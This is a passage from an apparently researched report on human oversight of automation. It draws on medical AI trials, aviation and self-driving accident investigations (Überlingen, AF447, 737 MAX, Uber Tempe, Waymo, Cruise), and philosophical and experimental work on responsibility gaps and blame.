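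Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. The final results, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), cover interval cancers, the ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

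Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screening rounds. Even if the number of these interval cancers had not changed, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78.5%. Some of those extra cancers might have been caught in time at the next round, or might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

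A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. The trial therefore supports using AI to decide which ones need a second reader, but it can't show how well the first reader caught the AI's mistakes or how the AI would have done alone.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people lose skills when a machine takes over their practice. Researchers could check this in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, because some clinics now use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study at four Polish centres that compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than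 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, so it cannot prove that using AI caused the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and it is unclear how the centres chose which later patients to examine without AI. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. However, the earlier group included more women, who are less likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have made the later detection rate higher. Even if AI did cause the decline, the study can't show whether the doctors lost skill or simply paid less attention on days without it. The study also found no fall in the detection of advanced adenomas or cancers.

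In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

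The researchers found no significant loss of skill, and no lasting gain once they adjusted for differences between patients. This weakens the Polish result but does not refute it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

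### Testing the remedies

Designers often propose that the machine should explain itself. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the studies differed in other ways too, so the explanations may not be the cause. An explanation can also raise the average score while letting more mistakes through. Take 1,000 cases in which the machine is wrong 50 times, and assume that people who reject its answer always choose the opposite one:

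| | Accept correct answers | Accept wrong answers | Final score | Machine's mistakes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 50% | 88% | 25 |
| Persuasive explanation | 97% | 75% | 93% | about 38 |

The numbers are invented, but *Cognitive reshaping* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Showing people what the automation is doing has also had mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped with automation of single components but not with automation that carried out whole procedures.

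Displaying the machine's confidence did not help significantly in the 2024 meta-analysis either. A newer trial had more success with a warning from outside the model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a test in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effects of the two warnings. It may also overstate the traffic light's benefit, because other models can probably spot an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one they would have made themselves.

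Making the person judge first should prevent the machine's answer from influencing theirs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the closest clinical test, a study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This method did better than conventional reading, but the benefit may have come from adding a third reader rather than from having the radiologists judge first. Judging first also takes as much human time as working without AI, and it doesn't help with cases that are hard for both the person and the machine.

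Planted errors are cases with a known mistake that an organisation adds to a reviewer's ordinary work. The trials with doctors show that they are a good way to measure automation bias, but not that they cure it. They provide data faster than waiting for real mistakes. A reviewer who checks 50 cases a day from a machine that errs 1 time in 100 would need about 200 working days to see 100 real mistakes. The organisation has to remove every planted error before it can affect anyone. Reviewers who know about the scheme may also be more alert than usual, which is good for safety but makes the results hard to apply elsewhere.

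Routing sends only some cases to people, as MASAI did with its second reader. Whether it helps depends on how well the machine identifies its doubtful cases. If the machine makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, a reviewer who checks every case and catches 40% of the mistakes lets 60 through. If she checks only the 1,000 most doubtful cases, she might have time to catch 70% of the mistakes among them. If those cases contain 80 of the mistakes, she catches 56 and 44 get through. If they contain only 40, she catches 28 and 72 get through. Nobody reviews the mistakes the machine makes with confidence, so an organisation that uses routing should also check a random sample of the other cases.

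### What a standard could require organisations to measure

A standard can't usefully require reviewers to be free of automation bias, but it can require an organisation to find out how much their check is worth:

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Share of the machine's mistakes that reviewers catch | Planted errors, and real mistakes that come to light later |
| Share of correct outputs that reviewers overrule | Cases with a known answer |
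| Scores of reviewers alone, the machine alone and both together | The same set of cases for all three |
| Reviewers' skill without the machine | Regular sessions with it switched off |
| Effect of workload | Catch rates at busy and quiet times |

The standard could require each organisation to state the catch rate that its safety case assumes and show that its reviewers achieve it, rather than set one pass mark for every industry. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of mistakes, reviewers would have to catch at least 96 of 100 planted errors. The planted errors should resemble the machine's real mistakes, because otherwise reviewers who catch only obvious ones would pass.

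The organisation would also need to repeat the measurements when the software changes. Between two versions of the mammography program described earlier, the share of screen-detected cancers with the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, so a hospital using the score to route cases would have sent its radiologists a different mix after the update. Small organisations will struggle to collect enough data on each person. At two planted errors a week, a single reviewer would take almost a year to see 100, so a standard might require results by team, and individual results only for reviewers who have seen enough planted errors.

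## Accident investigations and operating records

Accident investigations describe cases in which a division of decisions between humans and machines failed in real use, and operating records help show how often such failures happen. Both are incomplete, because investigators mostly study disasters and records often include counts but not causes.

### Two crews and two instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby traffic. It first gives a warning and, if the danger grows, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

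The German air accident investigators reconstructed the last two minutes in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alarm alerts a controller in Karlsruhe to the conflict, but he cannot reach Zurich by phone |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev, which is starting down, and "descend" to the Boeing |
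| 33 | A Tupolev co-pilot points out the "climb"; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If only the controller had given an instruction, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The collision resembles the case in which blended steering commands cancel out in front of an obstacle, except that each command went to a different aircraft.

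The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed, because nothing sent its instructions to the ground automatically. He was working alone at two desks while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the radar system had left him without direct phone lines to neighbouring centres for much of the time, and without the visual conflict alert, which he did not know was off.

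The Tupolev crew had a reason to obey the controller, because their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Each crew had followed an authority that some document supported. The BFU found that the international rules, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory.

### Putting the machine's instruction first

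A similar conflict had already occurred over Japan on 31 January 2001, when a crew manoeuvred against TCAS and two large airliners nearly collided. The investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision in Germany. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports that the agency wrote to its member states in August 2002 asking for urgent action, and then strengthened its procedures. In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever the controller told them.

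The amended procedures took effect in November 2003, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions*. The same rule now appears in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which requires pilots to respond to TCAS immediately and follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO also ranks stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) and ground proximity warnings above TCAS.

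The rule is unusual because it gives TCAS authority over the direction of the manoeuvre, although on most aircraft the pilot has to carry it out. The pilot has little right to choose a different direction. TCAS ranks above the controller mainly because the controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction, while the two TCAS units have already coordinated with each other.

A standard could settle this question because the alternatives were clear. It was more important that both crews follow the same one, machine or controller, than that they follow whichever was right more often.

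### How often pilots comply

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, examined pilots' responses to 1,176 TCAS instructions, using a year of radar data from western and central Europe. They judged the responses by two methods, and the results differed considerably.

| | Strict method | Lenient method |
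|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Followed correctly after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Went the opposite way after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Went the opposite way after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

The figures for opposite responses come from *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed that TCAS requires. The lenient method also allows for what the pilot could have achieved in the time available. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute when TCAS calls for a descent at 1,500. The pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react, then changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet a minute each second, which is the expected rate. Eight seconds after the instruction, the aircraft is descending at only about 450 feet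 a minute. This is a failure under the strict method, although the pilot did everything ICAO expects.

The choice of method matters most in estimating how often the deadliest error would occur, in which one crew follows TCAS while the other goes the opposite way, as at Überlingen. Both aircraft received an instruction in 172 encounters. If the rates at eight seconds applied to each crew independently, this error would occur in about two of those encounters by the lenient method and about 44 by the strict one. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method counts too many opposite responses, and IATA, the airlines' association, recommends the lenient one.

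Compliance was poor even by the lenient method. At eight seconds, another 31% of responses were in the right direction but too weak. When the instruction was to climb or descend rather than level off, correct responses never exceeded 33% by either method. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business pilots.

Radar cannot show why a pilot did not comply. EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots, who reported not following 15% of instructions. In 45% of those cases, the main reason was that they could see the other aircraft. ICAO warns, however, that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the instruction, particularly at night. The 15% is much lower than the radar figures, perhaps because pilots who responded too weakly to an instruction believed they had complied.

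Airlines' flight data could settle some of this, but IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (2025) notes that too few airlines share it. One remedy is to give the machine more of the control as well as the authority. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly the TCAS manoeuvre, or guides a pilot who is flying by hand. The function helps only if TCAS is working, and in two weeks of radar data, about 2% of airline flights had TCAS out of service or set to give warnings without instructions.

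People therefore do not reliably follow the rule, even though it has been clear for twenty years. After a committee decides who has authority, it still has to check whether people act accordingly.

### A handover without warning

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain had left to rest, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The co-pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft manually.

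The aircraft's flight controls still kept it nearly level, and the pilots needed to make only small corrections to keep the wings steady. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls made large, rapid movements and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. Flight Safety Foundation quotes the investigators, who thought that startle and emotional shock could explain his excessive inputs.

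After 46 seconds, a continuous warning indicated a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the co-pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The speed on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds and was by then correct again. The fault that caused the handover was nearly over, but the aircraft was now in much greater danger.

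The instruments made the stall harder to recognise. The flight director, a display that suggests which way to point the nose, at times showed a nose-up command. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speeds had become invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

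The captain returned 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and his colleagues told him they had lost control and tried everything. He had the authority to take over, but he did not know what had happened while he was away and had hardly any time to ask, because the whole emergency lasted 4 minutes and 23 seconds. In the A350 simulator trial described earlier, the returning captain was supposed to wait 15 minutes before taking part in decisions.

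Anyone who reads about the accident already knows that the aircraft was stalling, which makes it easy to judge this crew harshly. The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected one. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, but they often doubted the stall warning too. The accident shows how this kind of handover can fail, but estimating how often it fails would require the records of those other flights.

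### Taking control for a few seconds

On some fighter jets, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the jet is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns or become so absorbed in a target that they lose track of their altitude. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

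The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an automatic recovery at that moment, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot does not have to act but can override the recovery, according to Defence Blog.

Pilots would soon switch off a system that interrupted them whenever they flew low on purpose. The designers therefore ranked three requirements: first do no harm, then do not get in the pilot's way, then prevent collisions. The U.S. Air Force's version of the second is that the system should activate only when it has to. Waiting until the last moment keeps unwanted interventions rare. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the system does not need a camera to check whether the pilot is ready.

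Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS saved two pilots within four months of entering service in September 2014, one of them during a steep strafing attack. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

Published totals of aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Different dates and aircraft types may explain this. Counting a rescue requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is fairly safe to assume when the pilot was unconscious.

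The totals come mostly from organisations that developed, built or use the system, and they leave out unnecessary activations and crashes that it failed to prevent. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, which would avoid about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths. A count of rescues cannot confirm that estimate, which is about the system's design.

Avoiding the ground, as Auto GCAS does, is an easier problem than the one on flight 447, because a map shows where the ground is and pulling up is almost always right. The Airbus had lost a measurement that its autopilot needed, so an automatic manoeuvre based on the same readings could have been wrong.

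### Four seconds to respond

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX took control on the basis of a wrong reading. If the aircraft seemed to be approaching a stall during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for up to about ten seconds. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

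On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta. The captain used the switches on his control column to raise the nose, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released them. He countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected less. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

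In effect, the machine took back control whenever the pilot paused. The infusion pump specification described earlier rules this out by allowing only the nurse to restart automatic control.

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it within about four seconds, an assumption that guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed. If the movement continued, they could cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. That single test could not show how response times vary among pilots, but it was a good reason to measure them.

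There was some case for crediting pilots because, like the crane driver in the nuclear rules, they were already at the controls and had a known procedure. But they had much more to diagnose than the crane driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. In the real flights, that fault also shook a control column to warn of a stall and produced conflicting speed and altitude readings, so the pilots had to find the right problem among several alarms.

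The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted safety assessments to consider the effect of all the alerts a failure could set off, and manufacturers to use tested methods to check their assumptions about pilots. It also wanted aircraft systems to help pilots identify which failure to deal with first.

In November 2020, the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again after changes to its design and training:

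- MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount.
- It activates only once each time the aircraft approaches a stall.
- It cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilot is unable to control the aircraft with the column alone.
- Pilots must train for an MCAS activation in a simulator.

The first three reduce what the pilot has to do, so a pilot who takes ten seconds to understand the problem should now still be able to control the aircraft.

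The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew turned off the stabiliser's motor with the cut-out switches and landed safely. Someone who knew about only one of these flights could conclude either that the assumption about pilots was sound or that no crew could cope, depending on the flight. The Ethiopian crew also used the cut-out switches, but the same written procedure was harder to carry out in their situation because they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand at high speed.

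### One second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's automation held back on a true signal, whereas the 737 MAX's had acted too readily on a false one. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene.

The NTSB's investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so she was more than 100 metres away. It could have stopped in less than 30 metres by braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. But the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

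The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second after detecting such a danger because they were worried about false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car also began to slow slightly. She took the wheel just before the collision and braked after it.

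By then it was too late to avoid the collision, but braking could still have reduced the harm. A simple calculation suggests that braking hard for the full 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to between 25 and 35 km/h, depending on how quickly the brakes took effect.

Auto GCAS also waits to avoid unwanted interventions, but its designers chose the delay so that the machine could still complete the recovery. Uber's delay used up most of the remaining time and left the decision to a person who had received no warning. In the time-dependent rule described earlier, F(0.2) is practically zero. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly to keep the two systems from interfering.

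The NTSB found that the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking at her phone for much of the journey, and Arizona later prosecuted her. The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Afterwards, it put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay its own software imposed before braking for a hazard.

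### Taxis without a driver

Driverless taxis do not need an attentive person in the driver's seat. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of September 2025. It calculated that they were in 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities.

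This comparison is much better than one between city taxis and all American driving, but the company chose the streets and conditions, and its own researchers did the analysis. Human drivers also fail to report many minor crashes, so researchers must estimate them. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, which police usually record. A reduction as large as 91% would be hard to explain by these problems alone.

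The data on deaths are much weaker. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect only one or two deaths in 127 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower.

Waymo's remote staff do not normally drive the cars. When a car's software has low confidence about how to proceed, it can send them a question, and the software still does the driving after they answer.

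On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the street, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

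Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people support 800 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every two hours, for a total of about seven a minute. In a power cut, each car sends one every ten minutes, for a total of 80 a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait another 15 minutes before someone starts on it.

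This could have happened without anyone making an error of judgement. A rule requiring human confirmation at every dark signal would have made it worse. Reducing the number of requests helps, but it lets the car decide more on its own in conditions its designers thought unusual enough for a human check.

A stationary taxi is usually safer than one that keeps going, but a fallback manoeuvre can also cause harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the car then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 6 metres. Leaving the traffic lane is normally safer than staying in it, so the design would have looked sensible in almost every other case. California suspended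 the company's permits for driverless operation that month.

### Cars that ask the driver to take over

Few cars covered by UN Regulation 157 have reached customers. Honda leased about 100 in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in May 2022. At first Drive Pilot worked only up to 60 km/h, on certain motorways and in suitable conditions. Mercedes-Benz later raised the limit to 95 km/h, still well below the maximum the regulation allows.

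In August 2025, Reuters reported that Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved a similar system because of its cost, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. German newspapers reported in January 2026 that Mercedes-Benz would leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, also because of low demand and high costs. But General Motors announced in October 2025 that it planned to sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers look away on motorways.

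These decisions are weak evidence about whether drivers can take over safely. A system that works only in slow motorway traffic may sell poorly even if every handover succeeds. Its safety record would also be a poor guide to safety on faster roads, where a driver has less time and a stop in the lane is more dangerous.

A standards committee needs to know what share of transition demands ordinary owners answer in time after months of use. Manufacturers are well placed to provide this figure because Regulation 157 requires the cars to record each transition demand and each takeover.

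## Court cases, statutes and studies of blame

Investigators explain why an accident happened, but they do not decide who is held responsible. There were four different answers to who was responsible for the 2002 mid-air collision over southern Germany.

| Kind of responsibility | Question | Answer after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Whose task was it at the time? | The controller in Zurich had to keep the aircraft apart |
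| Moral | Who deserves blame? | A man whose wife and two children had died blamed the controller, and killed him in 2004 |
| Criminal | Who committed an offence? | In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company of negligent homicide and acquitted four others |
| Civil | Who must pay? | In 2006 a German court held the German state liable to the Russian airline |

The German court reasoned that air traffic control over German territory was the state's job, and that the state had never validly delegated it to the Swiss company. This reasoning did not depend on what the controller did that night. The legal questions also require different proof. A prosecutor has to prove one person's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a person claiming compensation usually has to show only that their case is more likely than not to be true. Some compensation claims require no proof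 that anyone was careless.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think that machines can leave the moral question without any answer. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued for this in four steps:

1. A person can justly be held responsible only if they had enough control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
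2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as specified, the operator is responsible, and if it does not, the maker is.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

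One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works and don't show that somebody built it badly.

The argument's last step is weak. Although the maker could not have predicted that particular wait, it could have predicted that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes leave people waiting. It could also have added a rule that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but it is the main issue for anyone writing a safety standard, because standards cover what designers do beforehand.

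The second step is also more lenient toward makers than modern safety practice. The driverless forklift in Washington State did what its manual specified, so on this view the responsibility would lie with the employer and the man under the forks. Under Guide 51, however, the designer would have had to anticipate that somebody would skip the emergency stop.

The third step applies to fewer machines than one might think, and the UN texts on automated driving are based on the assumption that it does not apply to cars. Software that does not change in use can still surprise its makers, but they can test the same version they sell.

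### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in debates about autonomous weapons, and diplomats adopted the phrase before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it.

The first, "tracking", is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, and would still do so if they were different. They give the example of a program that failed at this. It told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

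The second condition is "tracing". At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that responsibility for its use lies with the commander, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one meets the condition, even though everyone has been fairly reasonable, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a responsibility gap.

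Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, or even to be present. A driverless car could meet both, and a car could fail both even with an attentive person at the wheel. People also use the same phrase for a different view, that certain decisions must always stay with a human.

The Uber test car in Tempe did badly on tracking. It suppressed hard braking for one second, in line with the engineers' wish to avoid false alarms, even when a woman was in front of it. Tracing is harder to judge, because it depends on what particular engineers and managers understood. An assessor could interview them, but a company can train its staff to give the right answers. The theory's proponents acknowledge that someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. They would let the answer vary with the setting. They also allow designers to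 change the surroundings instead of the machine, for example by giving automated cars a separate lane if they can't deal safely with cyclists.

### No gap, or a harmless one

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny the gap, but they argue that the harm is either nobody's fault, as with a lightning strike, or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is machines that expose people to more risk than is morally acceptable.

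Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots produce responsibility gaps but doubts that the gaps must be a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this makes no sense, because calling something a gap already means that something that ought to be there is missing. That seems right about the word, but it doesn't settle whether anything ought to be there. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and argues that gaps are sometimes welcome. If every available choice seriously wrongs somebody, it may be a relief that no person has to choose.

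Much of this dispute is about whether people can be blamed only if they controlled the particular harmful act, or whether control over the decision to build and use the machine is enough. If control over that decision is enough, there will nearly always be somebody to blame, and quite possibly too many people. The answer matters less for compensation, because a legislature can make a manufacturer or an insurer pay without deciding that anyone deserves blame, as several legislatures have done.

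### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure may fall on the wrong person, the human operator, who usually had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the operator may absorb blame in the same way, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

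She picked these case studies because they fit the pattern, so they show that it exists but not how common it is. The idea also doesn't imply that the operator did nothing wrong.

The criminal case after the Tempe crash fits it fairly well. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. In 2020 a grand jury charged the car's operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. Federal investigators criticised both the operator and the company.

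Because of the plea, no jury weighed her phone use against the company's decisions to suppress hard braking and remove the second person from the car. If more of these cases went to trial, it would be easier to tell whether human operators are a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

Companies do sometimes face criminal consequences after a crash, but for conduct other than the driving. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The report left out that one of Cruise's driverless cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

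### Experiments on blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver shared control of the car with a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. The researchers varied who had made a mistake.

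| Crash | Who made a mistake | Who got more blame |
|---|---|---|
| The main driver was on a safe course, and the second driver stepped in and hit the pedestrian | Second driver only | The second driver, human or machine |
| The main driver was heading for the pedestrian, and the second driver failed to step in | Both | The human, in either role |

People readily blamed a machine that had erred alone, but blamed it less when a human had erred too. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on makers of cars with shared control, and that national safety rules might work better.

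Most crashes of supervised automation are of the second kind, in which the machine makes a mistake and the person doesn't correct it. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers, David Abbink and colleagues asked whether people make allowances for how hard it is to take over suddenly. Participants recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash, but they didn't reduce the driver's responsibility to match, and still blamed the driver most.

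In other experiments, Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for mistakes in the same situations. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation had caused it than when the human had. These results are compatible with the earlier findings because these two studies compared a machine's mistake with a human's, while in the second kind of crash above both make a mistake. People may hold machines to a higher standard and still blame the human more when both are at fault.

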